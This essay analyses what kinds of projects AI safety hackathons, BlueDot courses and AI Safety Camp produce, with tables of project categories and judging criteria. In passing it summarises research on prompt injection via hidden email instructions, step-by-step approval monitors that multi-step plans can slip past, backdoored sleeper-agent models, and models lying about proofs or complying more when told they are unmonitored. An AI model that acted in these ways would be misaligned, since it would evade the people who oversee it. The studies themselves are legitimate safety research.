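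Organizers could still provide starter material for conceptual work, such as a few short examples to show newcomers what a finished contribution looks like, along with a good brief. But teams couldn't use these to check whether their arguments hold before the weekend ends. Mathematical questions are a partial exception, because a computer can check a proof if the team can state it formally.

Starter code also favors experiments that need only a model. It can't supply participants for a study of whether a chatbot changes people's minds, or a company willing to share customer service transcripts for analysis. The manipulation hackathon offered starter templates and gave real-world analysis its own track, but code could help a team testing a model in isolation much more than one studying manipulation in real-world use.

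Computing credits also steer teams toward projects that can use them. In late 2025, Apart told donors that its partners gave each hackathon team $400 of free computing. A team writing an argument has little use for that. It might benefit more if the organizer paid for a few hours with a specialist who could tell it which objections people have already answered.

Coding agents have probably made starter code less important than it was in 2022, since a team can ask an agent to write a starter notebook, but they do not change the tracks or how judges score projects.

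### Scoring a benchmark and an argument

Kran also advises organizers to take care over their judging criteria, because participants use them to decide what to prioritize. He gives as an example the three used at Apart's Agent Security Hackathon, an event about the safety of AI systems that act on a user's behalf:

- Agent safety: does the project advance the field, so that people know more about detecting dangerous agents, protecting against them or building safer ones?
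- AI safety: does it solve a concrete problem, and if someone carried it through fully, would a world with superintelligence be at least slightly safer?
- Methodology: did the team do the work well, is the code available for review, and should the results hold beyond the cases in the report?

Two invented entries, both competent, show how these criteria might work. The first is a small benchmark of 60 tasks in which an agent reads an email containing a hidden instruction. The team tested three models and published their code. The second is an eight-page argument, without code, that a system that approves an agent's actions one at a time cannot be relied on to stop an agent whose plan consists of individually harmless steps, however well it judges each step.

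The AI safety criterion contains two questions that pull in different directions, and the methodology criterion depends on what the judge thinks about missing code. These scores, out of 5, are also invented:

| Criterion, and how the judge reads it | Benchmark | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| Agent safety | 4 | 3 |
| AI safety, with weight on solving a concrete problem | 4 | 2 |
| AI safety, with weight on a world with superintelligence | 2 | 4 |
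| Methodology, with code expected | 4 | 2 |
| Methodology, with code expected only where it applies | 4 | 4 |

The argument loses a point on agent safety because it mainly explains why one kind of protection fails, while the benchmark gives a definite result about three agents. The argument loses two more points on methodology if the judge expects code. A judge who looks for a concrete problem solved will also prefer the benchmark, because it gives developers a test they can run right away.

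The question about superintelligence could reverse this. Success rates for three models from one year may mean very little once much more capable systems exist. If the argument is right, it applies to any agent that can plan and matters more as agents get better at planning.

A judge who wants a concrete problem solved and expects code prefers the benchmark to the argument by 12 to 7. If that judge doesn't penalize the argument for lacking code, the benchmark still wins by 12 to 9. With a judge who thinks mainly about superintelligence but expects code, the benchmark wins by 10 to 9. The argument wins, by 11 to 10, only if the judge thinks mainly about superintelligence and doesn't penalize the missing code. Different scores would change the margins, but two judges could apply the same criteria in good faith and choose different winners.

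The AI and biosecurity hackathon scored entries on novelty, impact, rigor and clarity, and asked for code and data only "if applicable". An argument has a better chance under those criteria. Judges can assess its rigor without a repository, and the benchmark might lose a point for novelty if hidden instructions in emails are a familiar attack. But the tracks at that event mostly asked participants to build or test tools, and neutral criteria do little for conceptual projects if the brief has already discouraged people from attempting them.

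Judges can also reward understanding in a coding contest. The Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* cover a competition to estimate properties of simple neural networks with random weights. Some prizes depend on a score, but two others, of $10,000 and $20,000, go to whichever method the center thinks does most to improve understanding of the problem. The center says it is less interested in entries that depend heavily on carefully tuned constants or opaque code optimized by a language model. Judges who have studied a problem closely can apply this standard, but it may be harder for a hackathon judge who is new to the question.

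### Why arguments are hard to judge

A judge can quickly check some parts of an experiment, such as whether the code runs and whether a chart supports the sentence next to it. To assess an argument, the judge has to follow the reasoning, look for a missing objection and decide whether the conclusion matters. Experienced researchers often disagree about such questions, even about experiments.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how much researchers disagree about the quality of proposed AI safety experiments. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety. Four researchers scored each proposal, working alone at first, with an average of six minutes per proposal. When one researcher preferred one of two proposals written for the same question, the others agreed 53 percent of the time, barely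 better than chance.

The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs, for about four minutes per proposal, and revised their scores. Discussion did not help overall, as agreement with researchers outside the pair was 49 percent. It did help when a researcher reported strong confidence, which happened in only 65 of the 353 comparisons. Agreement in those cases reached 68 percent.

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. After limiting how often any one proposal could appear, they had 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the preferred choice 77 percent of the time. The best AI model they tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, and most of the others did no better than chance. The 77 percent applies to pairs selected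 because one proposal seemed clearly better. Hackathon judges also have to score close cases, so 53 percent may be the more relevant figure.

Recordings of the discussions suggest why people disagreed. Baig and colleagues attributed 23 percent of disagreements to different expectations about the evidence, such as whether a technique would generalize or how future AI systems would behave. They attributed another 21 percent to researchers weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently. In 17 percent, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9 percent, one did not know about relevant earlier work.

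All the proposals were for experiments, so the study does not compare conceptual work with empirical work, and any conclusion about how they differ is an inference. The researchers had to judge each proposal on its reasoning and likely value because it had no results yet. Running the experiment would settle some disputes, such as whether a technique generalizes. Judges of a finished conceptual report still have to decide whether its reasoning is sound and whether it matters, much as the researchers did with the proposals. This suggests that judges will agree less about finished arguments than about finished experiments, but it would take a study of real hackathon scores to show it.

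Limited time can make arguments harder to judge than benchmarks. The biosecurity hackathon had more than 40 judges and expected at least 100 teams. If three judges read each of 100 reports, every judge would read seven or eight. In twenty minutes, a judge can probably see whether a benchmark has code and a reasonable sample, but may not be able to find the flaw in an eight-page argument or be confident that there isn't one. A judge who can't tell will be tempted to give a middling score.

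Disagreement between judges can help an argument. Suppose every benchmark gets a 4 from both of its judges, while each judge independently gives an argument either a 5 or a 2, with equal probability. The argument averages only 3.5, but a quarter of the time both judges give it a 5 and it beats every benchmark. At an event with many entries and few prizes, unusual work may therefore do quite well when it gets the right judges. Arguments suffer more if cautious judges give all of them a 3, because then none can beat a benchmark.

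*TASTE* gives organizers reason for caution about using an AI model for a first sort of hundreds of entries, and not only because of the 60 percent figure. Baig and colleagues told the models, like the human researchers, not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, but the models often did so anyway. With the question removed, their accuracy improved by 17 percentage points, though on just 18 pairs. A hackathon brief plays a similar role to that question, so an AI judge might reward teams for staying close to the brief even when the organizers wanted to be surprised.

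An easier improvement would be to ask judges how confident they are in each score. When unsure judges give a conceptual report low scores, the organizers could pass it to someone who knows the subject.

### The same briefs without a deadline

To estimate roughly how much the organizers' choices could explain, suppose that each of the 70 teams at the manipulation hackathon had unlimited time and picked one of the 16 suggestions at random. About four teams would have chosen the theoretical one. Including the three suggestions that leave some room for argument raises the number to 17 or 18. At least three-quarters of the projects would still have involved data, code or a prototype. At the METR hackathon, every project would have been an evaluation.

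At an event with a narrow theme, the brief alone could produce most of the tilt toward experiments. This is an estimate of what the organizers' choices could do, but teams do not choose projects at random. Some ignore the suggestions, and many may have come because they wanted to build something. The figure would also be lower for a broad event such as the June 2026 hackathon, where teams could enter a policy analysis under AI governance.

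The deadline may still affect projects by shaping the briefs. Apart's preference for approachable topics fits that explanation, as do METR's estimates of a few hours for each contribution. But METR wanted the same tasks even without a hackathon, the Mexican organizers were following local strengths, and the manipulation brief was based on a view about what the field lacks. Those reasons would still apply with a longer deadline. A few events on theory and policy are a better test, because they kept the weekend format and changed the brief.

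## What sprint participants have produced

Published entries from seven events mostly follow their event's theme, as expected if organizers' briefs matter as much as they seemed to at the manipulation hackathon. Nearly all the interpretability projects come from an interpretability hackathon, and nearly all the policy papers from a governance one.

Outside the governance event, the entries also support the claim that short programs mostly produce work that can be tested quickly. Almost every team built or measured something rather than writing an argument. But there were fewer evaluations and jailbreak studies, and more tools, than people worried about sprints would expect.

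### Sorting the projects

A count needs rules for what goes where. The one below uses six categories:

- Evaluations include benchmarks.
- Attack studies include jailbreak studies. They measure how well a safeguard or an institution holds up against misuse, or demonstrate that it doesn't.
- Interpretability projects include studies of how a model develops during training.
- Mitigations and tools are supposed to prevent, detect or repair a problem, or to help people write safer software.
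- Governance projects are about laws, institutions or policy.
- Conceptual projects include classifications, but not work with a measurement or a policy proposal.

This section groups projects by their main product. For example, one team at a hackathon on deception used interpretability methods to look for signs of deception in a model's activations. Its project counts as a mitigation because the team wanted to detect and reduce the deception, though another person could reasonably put it elsewhere.

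Complete or nearly complete lists of entries exist for two events. Apart Research's *The Interpretability Hackathon* gives the titles of 24 of the 25 entries from November 2022, and its *AI Governance* gives all 47 from a weekend in March 2023. A title is weak evidence of what an entry is about, and some titles, such as "Code of the Heart", are too vague for the entry to be classified.

For three events, the summaries cover only the projects that judges liked best. Apart Research described four winners and an honorable mention from its December 2022 AI testing hackathon, which had 11 entries. A 2024 sprint on AI and democracy had 23 entries and four winners. *Finding Deception in Language Models* (Kran and Vaidheeswaran, 2024) describes the top eight of 21 entries to a June 2024 hackathon.

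The two most recent groups of projects are from 2026. Apart Research's research page has abstracts of nine projects from a May hackathon on secure program synthesis, which means using AI to write software that a computer can check against a precise specification. AI Safety México named 11 of the 19 projects from its part of the June hackathon.

| Event | Projects counted | Evaluation | Attack | Interpretability | Mitigation or tool | Governance | Conceptual | Unclear |
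|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability, Nov. 2022 | 24 of 25 | 2 | 1 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| AI testing, Dec. 2022 | 5 of 11, winners only | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI governance, March 2023 | all 47 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 28 | 9 | 8 |
| AI and democracy, 2024 | 4 of 23, winners only | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deception, June 2024 | 8 of 21, winners only | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
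| Program synthesis, May 2026 | 9 with abstracts | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mexican hubs, June 2026 | 11 of 19 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 108 | 10 | 8 | 20 | 18 | 31 | 10 | 11 |
| Total without the governance event | 61 | 9 | 8 | 20 | 17 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

"Winners" here includes honorable mentions. The 108 projects are about 6 percent of the 1,700 submitted to Apart's sprints, and they are not a random sample.

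### What the counts show

Governance is the largest category overall, but only because one event had 47 entries, all of them listed. The last row is more informative about technical sprints, and 54 of its 61 projects are evaluations, attack studies, interpretability projects, or mitigations and tools. Only "An Intuitive Logic for Understanding Autoregressive Language Models" looks conceptual, judging by its title.

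Classifying the doubtful cases differently wouldn't change the result much. If we counted all three unclear projects as conceptual, along with "The State Is Not Enough" from Mexico, which the table counts as governance, five of the 61 projects would be conceptual, or 8 percent.

The number of evaluations depends more on judgment. One team at the testing hackathon planted hidden triggers in models and called the result a benchmark, though the table lists it as an attack study. If that project, a Mexican study of slang and a May 2026 comparison of feedback methods were counted as evaluations, the total would rise from nine to 12, which is still only 20 percent of the 61.

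Tools are surprisingly common. Outside the interpretability and governance events, 17 of the 37 projects are mitigations or tools, and seven are evaluations. Almost half of those tools came from the program synthesis hackathon, where the organizers asked for them. According to Apart Research's *The Secure Program Synthesis Hackathon*, participants were to build a prototype, and one track was for tools that extract formal specifications from documents or old code.

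Jailbreak studies in the strict sense are rare. The clearest case is "Slang Bypass", the Mexican project, which tested for alignment failures in regional Spanish. A winning team at the democracy sprint similarly tested whether attacks could recover hazardous information from a model trained to forget it. The other attack studies covered topics such as disinformation, hidden triggers and whether an AI system can fool the software that labels its internal features.

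All four winners at the democracy sprint were attack studies. Again the brief explains a lot, because Apart Research had invited people to demonstrate risks from AI to society and to suggest concrete ways of reducing them. One would expect roughly the same result however long participants had.

The Mexican projects are more varied, as one would expect from an event with four broad tracks. The topics AI Safety México lists include defenses against jailbreaks, deepfake detection, legal hallucinations and public policy. They do not include interpretability or alignment theory, which is consistent with the organizers' decision to start from existing local work.

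The governance weekend is the strongest evidence in the table that an event's brief can influence the kind of work participants produce more than the time limit does. At least 37 of its 47 entries were governance or conceptual work, and only two clearly involved measuring or building something. Participants also seem to have clustered around particular prompts, since so many teams are unlikely to have thought of the same few questions independently. Four titles are about classifying the risks of AI, three mention GPT-6 (then a hypothetical future model), and eight concern democracy or the political process.

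### How much winners can tell

The three rows that list only winners are weaker evidence, because if judges gave every prize to experiments, any conceptual entries would be missing from those rows. The testing hackathon gives slight evidence of how stable judges' choices are. Its two judges, Haydn Belfield and Esben Kran, ranked the entries separately and agreed on the top four and the honorable mention. They agreed much more than the researchers in *TASTE* did when comparing proposals. Finished experiments may be easier to judge than proposals, or some of the other entries may have been obviously weaker. Two people working on the same event may also have similar preferences.

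The table also leaves out people who gave up. The testing hackathon had 63 sign-ups, but only 34 people submitted anything. The democracy sprint had 153 sign-ups, and about 60 people submitted. If people who attempted conceptual questions were more likely to run out of time, as the toy model predicts, even a complete list of entries would underrepresent them. The full lists therefore can't show what participants wanted to work on when they arrived.

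### What a weekend's result looks like

The categories indicate little about quality, and the better projects show that an evaluation can take a good deal of thought. *Hollow Proofs*, from the program synthesis hackathon, examined whether language models lie about their own work. In honesty tests, lies are often hard to distinguish from mistakes, because a model that gives a false answer may not know the right one.

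The team got around this by having models write proofs in Verus, a tool that checks whether a program written in Rust meets its specification. Verus can report whether a proof holds and whether it passes only because the model inserted an assumption it should have proved. The team therefore had an independent record of whether the model had succeeded and whether it had cheated.

The wording of the question also mattered. A model that wrongly says its proof is complete may just be overconfident. But a model asked whether its last check passed only has to report a result it has already seen, so the team counted a false answer as a lie. The test also gives no verdict when a model's stated beliefs are too unreliable to interpret.

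The team wrote 121 tasks and ran a pilot on two versions of the open model DeepSeek-V4. Both versions reported their results honestly under deadline pressure, although both had shown that they knew how to cheat. Two models from one family can't support a general conclusion about AI honesty. The distinction between asking for an observation and asking for a prediction is probably more useful than the pilot's results. The table records the project only as an evaluation, so it understates the amount of conceptual work.

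Sprint participants have also found quickly testable subproblems in questions that will take years to settle. A February 2023 hackathon focused on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that may know more than their supervisors. One top project tried to automate an existing way of testing oversight methods. Another used Codenames, a word game in which the players have different information, to measure how well people and language models coordinate, according to *Automated Sandwiching and Quantifying Human LLM Cooperation*. It is much harder to judge from a summary whether these subproblems were good ones.

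US federal agencies ask the public to comment on proposed rules, and *Artificial Advocates*, a winner at the democracy sprint, tested whether people could distinguish AI-written comments from real ones. Sam Patterson, Jeremy Dolan and their teammates surveyed 38 people, who were often unsure. That is too few for a precise estimate. If each person had judged one comment and half had been wrong, the margin of error would have been about 16 percentage points either way. Still, the project shows that teams can study people in a weekend, even if starter code makes experiments on a model alone easier.

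Some results depend on very small differences. *Does Oracle Quality Matter?*, another project from the program synthesis hackathon, studied how to help a model fix code that has failed a formal check. Normally the model receives the checker's error message and tries again. The team added a second model that suggested cases where the code might go wrong, and tested both setups on 50 programming tasks.

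The extra feedback did not change how many tasks the model eventually solved. The share it solved by the second attempt rose from 66 to 72 percent, a difference of three tasks out of 50, and the team described this as an improvement in early convergence. Of the 42 tasks the model solved under both arrangements, it solved nine faster with the extra feedback and six slower. If the feedback made no difference and each of those 15 tasks was equally likely to be solved faster or slower, a split at least that uneven would occur about 61 percent of the time.

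A stronger second model then helped solve one task that had gone unsolved in every earlier test, by pointing out a missing step in the proof. The team concluded that the quality of the feedback matters more than simply having it. That may well be true, but one task is weak evidence. With more time, the team could study the same question better by running the comparison on several hundred tasks.

A team can also find that its test was too easy. A March 2025 project in Apart Research's *Apart Sprints* compared five ways for an AI monitor to spot backdoors in code, including a new one in which the monitor argues both sides before deciding. The test had 20 examples, and all five monitors caught every backdoor. The team reported that its new monitor gave fuller explanations, but nobody could tell from the scores whether it was better at detection. The obvious next step, given another week, would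 have been to write harder examples.

### When the measurement is wrong

*This Is Fine(-tuning)*, the honorable mention from December 2022, had a flaw that more examples would not have fixed. Jan Wehner and three teammates proposed measuring how well a language model withstands bad training data by training it on wrong answers to a task and recording how far its performance fell as it saw more of them. A model whose performance fell slowly would count as robust.

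A commenter on Apart's announcement pointed out that this measure rewards models for being slow to learn anything. A model that answered "42" to every question would get a perfect score, because no amount of bad data could change its answers. The commenter suggested also training the model on good data and comparing how much it learned from each.

This objection is serious, and raising it required no experiment. The judges raised a different concern in their published comment, that the method would probably need a new benchmark for every task. An hour spent looking for a useless model that would score well might have improved the project more than another day of coding. Conceptual researchers routinely make this kind of check, and newcomers can learn it from one example like this.

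Confounding is another risk. At the deception hackathon, Siddharth Reddy Bakkireddy and Rakesh Reddy Bakkireddy asked whether they could detect deception by GPT-3.5-turbo without seeing inside the model. They collected 1,200 responses to 300 prompts and compared measurements such as response time and the number of tokens (the chunks of text a model processes). Deceptive responses tended to take longer and to use a different number of tokens.

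This is an interesting finding about a closed model, but response time also depends on the answer's length and how busy the company's servers are. The instructions that produce deception may simply produce longer answers. To show that the signal comes from deception, researchers would want to compare honest and deceptive answers of equal length, collected at the same times of day. The project came third and, as a pilot, gave later researchers a specific hypothesis to test.

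Some results also go out of date. Another team at the deception hackathon built a benchmark from Werewolf, a party game in which a few players have secret roles and must mislead the rest. Over 500 games, models from OpenAI and Anthropic did no better than a random baseline and failed to deceive as a group. These results from June 2024 are weak evidence about the far more capable models of 2026, but the benchmark is still useful if someone reruns it. An evaluation can therefore stay useful for longer than an observation about one model usually does.

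Small interpretability results can also be useful because other people can easily check them. At a hackathon in January 2023, one of the 15 entries reported a single neuron in GPT-2 Large, an early language model, that encodes the word "an". Alignment Jam (2023) asked judges to consider whether teams had tested their ideas on more than one or two prompts, and whether others could easily reproduce the work. A claim about one neuron does well on the second criterion because anyone can download the model and examine it. But such a result is far from enough to show whether a model is safe.

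A lenient definition of a reportable result lets teams submit partly failed tools as easily as working ones. *CwicSpec*, an attempt to guess the specifications of C functions from their behavior, reported that its prototype did too little to narrow down the possibilities it had to search.

### Apart's papers and their labels

Apart's published papers appear to support the worry even more strongly. Its research page lists 13 from May 2023 to November 2024, of which seven are labeled "interpretability", two "benchmarks" and one "conceptual". The other three are unlabeled, but judging by their titles, two evaluate AI models' hacking abilities or the tests for those abilities, and one is about verified circuits inside language models.

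*Sleeper Agents*, the paper labeled conceptual, describes a large experiment. Researchers trained language models to behave badly when a particular trigger appeared, then tested whether standard safety training would remove the behavior, which often persisted. The paper's importance is partly conceptual, because it made a long-discussed worry about deceptive AI concrete. But under the scheme used for the sprint entries, it would count as an attack study or an evaluation, and none of the 13 papers would clearly be conceptual.

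In a comment written during a fundraising campaign, Esben Kran of Apart Research said that most of the organization's earliest papers dealt with mechanistic interpretability because that was its former research director's focus. Weekend deadlines don't explain the pattern, because the papers are the output of a research organization, and turning even a good hackathon project into a paper takes much longer than two days.

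Kran had a reason to play down Apart's interest in interpretability, because he was answering a view of Apart that he considered mistaken, but the papers' dates fit his account reasonably well. Five of the seven earliest papers on the list are labeled interpretability, compared with one of the four latest. He said later work concentrated on the science of evaluations, the overlap between AI safety and other fields, and "dark patterns", or designs that manipulate users. He also argued that Apart would find funding more easily if it chased popular topics.

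If he is right, one senior person's interests shaped a large part of Apart's early published record. They may also have shaped the sprints, since Apart ran interpretability hackathons in November 2022 and January 2023. But the change was largely from one kind of empirical work to another. According to the same page, Apart publishes "rigorous empirical work", such as evaluations and interpretability. With that aim, it would probably publish few purely conceptual papers even if its hackathons were longer.

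### Compared with the rest of the field

Most people in AI safety also do experiments, so the large number of experiments at hackathons is weak evidence that hackathons favor them. In 2025, the areas of technical AI safety with the most organizations and staff were a miscellaneous group of mostly empirical research, the safety of language models, and interpretability. Interpretability has been the largest category of safety papers at the three leading machine learning conferences since 2019, and the number of those papers grew from 101 in 2023 to 744 in 2025.

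For evaluations, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) gives a rough baseline. It sorts a year's research, up to the end of November 2025, into agendas, meaning groups of papers with similar aims or methods. Five of its evaluation agendas contain 69 papers between them:

| Evaluation agenda | Papers |
|---|---|
| Capabilities in general | 34 |
| Ability to act autonomously | 13 |
| Awareness of self and situation | 11 |
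| Biological and chemical weapons | 6 |
| Progress toward human-level AI | 5 |

These five agendas account for roughly 9 percent of the review's 800 or so links. That is a minimum for evaluations, because the review has other evaluation agendas too. Of the 61 sprint projects, nine, or 15 percent, are evaluations. The numbers are too small and the baseline is too rough to conclude that sprints produce an unusual share of evaluations.

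The comparison has other problems. The review leaves out policy and much of the work on misuse, which were the subjects of the governance and democracy events. It also covers work that somebody thought worth publishing, while hackathon entries only had to be submitted on time. And most of the sprint projects that appear in full lists date from before 2025, when the field was smaller and its researchers had different interests.

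Outside the event devoted to interpretability, only two of 37 technical projects were about interpretability, and both came from the testing hackathon. This is evidence against the claim that a short deadline by itself pushes people toward small interpretability experiments, but it is weak because the democracy and program synthesis briefs left little room for such experiments.

Whether sprints produce unusually little conceptual work depends on how much technical safety research is conceptual, which is hard to estimate. If the share is 10 percent, the chance of finding no more than one conceptual project in a random sample of 61 is about 1 percent, so sprints would look unusual. If the share is 5 percent, the chance is 18 percent, and finding only one would be unremarkable. If the projects with doubtful titles are also conceptual, the sprint total is five, which is consistent even with a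 10 percent share. In the three-month program SPAR, about 5 percent of projects came under philosophy of AI, which suggests that the lower figure isn't absurd.

That calculation treats the projects as a random sample, but they are far from random. Teams at the same event share a brief, speakers and often starter code, so 24 entries to an interpretability hackathon reflect the organizer's choice of topic more than 24 separate choices by participants. The same is true of most other events. The six on Apart's calendar from October 2025 to April 2026 were about forecasting, defensive technology, manipulation, technical governance, AI control (keeping AI systems safe even if they try to cause harm) and biosecurity. Someone who wanted to work on the foundations of alignment would have had to fit the question into one of these topics or wait for another event.

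The counts therefore can't separate the effect of a deadline from that of a theme, or show what participants would have chosen for themselves. Classifying all 216 entries from the June 2026 event would be a better test, because its four broad tracks left room for most kinds of work. The 11 named projects from Mexico are about a twentieth of those entries.

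## Course capstones and longer projects

Giving newcomers more time does not reliably lead to more conceptual work. AI Safety Camp, which lasts three months, has produced much more of it than the weekend sprints, but none of the projects that BlueDot Impact chose to publish from one recent round of its five-week course were conceptual. The two programs also differ in whom they admit and who picks the problem, which may matter more than their length.

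### Twenty-five hours over five weeks

BlueDot Impact's Technical AI Safety Project Sprint is free and online. Applicants should already be comfortable coding, because mentors help narrow down ideas but don't teach programming. BlueDot gives priority to graduates of its Technical AI Safety course but also considers people with equivalent knowledge. Every week, about eight participants spend an hour discussing their progress with an AI safety expert. Everyone finishes by publishing a blog post and a thread on X.

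The Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker lists a wide range of subjects: alignment, interpretability, evaluations, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), AI control and scalable oversight. BlueDot describes a narrower range of work, telling applicants that they will extend a paper or improve research code. Its examples of past work include reproducing METR's findings and repeating existing evaluations.

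People who don't code can do a written project. BlueDot suggests a post reflecting on one of its courses or discussing ways they could contribute to AI safety, neither of which is conceptual research. Someone with a new idea about eliciting latent knowledge could probably get permission to pursue it, but the course description doesn't suggest that kind of project. The description presents writing as the alternative for people without technical skills, although theoretical work on alignment can demand a lot of mathematics.

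In a post on BlueDot Impact's blog, Sam Dower advises participants to have AI write all their code and to use the time saved to run more experiments and work longer on the write-up. He wants them to develop "research taste", which he describes as choosing experiments, forming hypotheses and learning from surprising results.

### What people did with the extra weeks

BlueDot Impact published 13 projects from the January 2026 round, rating five "top" and eight "outstanding". Six are evaluations, four are interpretability projects and three are mitigations or tools, under the same rules used for the sprint entries. All four interpretability projects were rated "top". At least nine of the 13 started from a particular earlier paper or benchmark, as the course description suggests.

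These are the projects BlueDot liked best, so there may well be an unpublished conceptual project. The round is still a useful comparison with a weekend sprint because both take about the same number of hours. Spreading those hours over five weeks did not visibly change the mix of projects, though it may have led to more careful experiments.

Alexis Wang, for example, examined a sycophancy benchmark that gives a model a real moral conflict from a Reddit forum, then a version rewritten from the other person's point of view. A model that sides with the narrator both times counts as sycophantic. Wang found that 52 percent of the rewritten posts had lost important details. If a rewrite leaves out what the narrator did wrong, a model could reasonably side with both narrators. Using only the faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate of sycophancy by 13 percentage points.

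Naama Rozen followed up an experiment in which some models complied with harmful requests more often when told that nobody was monitoring the conversation. Llama-3.1-70B had refused either way, which could mean that monitoring didn't affect its behavior or that it hadn't processed what it was told. Rozen inserted reasoning about the monitoring into the model's scratchpad, where it works through a problem before answering, and it still almost always refused.

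A result like that is hard to interpret if the method could never have changed the model's behavior. Rozen therefore added a condition in which the inserted reasoning put helpfulness above safety, and the model complied with 25 percent of requests in the monitored setting. She also noticed that the model sometimes wrote that it was accepting a request and then refused. Counting those statements as compliance would have overstated the compliance rate in that condition by about 16 percentage points.

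The 2022 project on resistance to bad training data needed checks of this kind. Some weekend teams also make them, including the *Hollow Proofs* team, so these examples can't show that the extra weeks were the reason for the checks. But they fit the idea that time between working sessions helps people notice problems.

More time also helps when a plan fails. Mutalib Begmuratov intended to replicate a study of jailbreaks written as poems, but the paper did not give enough detail. After talking to his mentor, he switched to evaluating whether models will try to persuade users of conspiracy theories. All four models he tested did so at least 85 percent of the time. A weekend team might not have recovered from the false start, but he had time for another attempt and used it on another replication.

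### What the grants paid for

The course's grants also favored experiments. Under the March 2026 rules in BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Small Grants for the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Project Sprint*, most participants could expect $50 to $100 for initial experiments and up to $500 after promising results. The money could cover computing, hosting or access to papers, but not the participant's time, which is nearly all that someone developing an argument needs.

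By April 2026, BlueDot Impact had made 77 rapid grants totaling over $50,000, mostly to course participants and facilitators. BlueDot wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that most of the grants paid for computing and model access so that people could run evaluations, train small models and replicate safety research. These grants were typically a few hundred dollars each.

BlueDot Impact also named six grants that did not fit this pattern but that it considered among its most valuable:

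- $8,000 for Zac Saber to leave a startup program and test an idea for an AI safety company;
- $5,000 for Aaron Maiwald to attend a biosecurity conference and meet senior people in the field;
- $4,800 for AI Safety Poland to hold meetups around the country;
- $4,200 for Eitán Sprejer to run the project sprint in Buenos Aires;
- $3,000 for Justin Dollman to lead a weekly reading group on evaluations;
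- $1,000 for Sally Gao to run meetups in New York.

These add up to $26,000, so about half of the money went to people and events, even though most of the grants went to experiments. BlueDot funded them and judged their value early on, and it gave attendance figures for only some of them. None of the six paid anyone to work on a conceptual problem.

The terms have since become more generous. BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Grants* now offers up to $20,000 and covers time and living costs. It has awarded $4.3 million in 1,362 grants, an average of about $3,200. A newcomer can ask for money to spend a month reading and thinking, which removes one financial reason to prefer an experiment. Applicants must still show that they can make progress.

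### Prizes in 2024

BlueDot's earlier alignment course gave prizes for the projects at the end. The categories changed between the March round, described in BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment project prize categories*, and the autumn round, described by Jones (2024), in *October 2024 AI Alignment project prize categories*. These were the first prizes:

| Category | March 2024 | October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
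| Technical research | none | £200 |
| Scalable oversight | £100 | none |
| Interpretability | £100 | none |
| Governance | £200 | £200 |
| Forecasting, risk analysis or strategy | £100 | none |
| Education, outreach or community building | £100 | £100 |
| Interactive deliverable | £200 | £100 |
| Building an organization | £200 | none |

The technical research prize was for new approaches or significant insights into existing problems, and theoretical work could qualify. The two narrower technical prizes in March were for a significant contribution to the relevant subfield, through research or by building something such as a software library. The governance prize was for progress on a particular intervention, and the education prize was for work that strengthened the field. An interactive deliverable could be a game, simulation or website that communicated an idea. The organization prize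 required a plan for how a new organization would have an effect, and evidence that participants had started.

The forecasting and strategy prize favored conceptual work the most, since it was for a new contribution that might change how people think about AI safety. The October round no longer included it. Neither round had a category for evaluations or jailbreak studies, so the prizes did not favor those in particular. The March prizes can hardly have affected which problems participants chose, because BlueDot announced the categories after participants had described their projects.

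### Three months at AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp invites project proposals before it recruits team members, so newcomers choose from other people's questions. Its call for members for the tenth edition, held from January to April 2025, included a summary of each project and usually its leader's name. Two projects still needed a leader, one on limiting the computing power used to train AI and the other on a campaign to stop AI development.

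AI Safety Camp later listed the outputs of 27 projects. The table sorts them by main product, using the same rules as for the sprint entries. It also repeats the sprint totals, excluding the governance event.

| Program | Projects | Evaluation | Attack | Interpretability | Mitigation or tool | Governance | Conceptual | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekend sprints | 61 | 9 | 8 | 20 | 17 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
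| BlueDot, January 2026, best projects only | 13 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI Safety Camp, 2025 | 27 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 0 |

Seven of the camp's 27 projects (26 percent) are conceptual, compared with 2 percent of the sprint projects. One of the seven, a review of methods for steering models through their internal representations, is a doubtful case, and excluding it would lower the share to 22 percent. Another project, on designing AI tools for developing theories, is listed in the table as a tool but had a large conceptual part. Counting it as conceptual would raise the share from 26 to 30 percent. The governance column includes two campaigning projects.

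Evaluations, attack studies and interpretability, the kinds of projects that sprints supposedly favor, make up a third of the camp's list, compared with 61 percent of the sprint projects. Much of that gap comes from the hackathon devoted to interpretability. Without it, the sprint figure is 43 percent.

### How newcomers worked on theory

Three of the seven conceptual projects were in agent foundations, the mathematical study of how idealized agents reason and make decisions. *Understanding Trust*, led by Abram Demski, is the best documented. It concerns whether an agent's properties persist when it modifies itself or designs a successor. For example, an AI system that always lets people switch it off might not keep that property if it could rewrite its own code. A set of properties "tiles" if having them in both the original agent and its successor guarantees that no modification will change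 them. Demski looked for conditions under which properties tile.

A newcomer could spend a whole weekend working out what this question means. Demski gave a talk on his research most weeks and met each of the four participants individually. They helped him revise a paper on the approach, and two became coauthors. In terms of the toy model, having a teacher who already knew the problem sharply cut the participants' setup hours. They also did not need to produce a new theory by April, because improving an existing paper was a useful result. A program could offer both advantages in less than three months, although a weekend would leave little time for the teaching.

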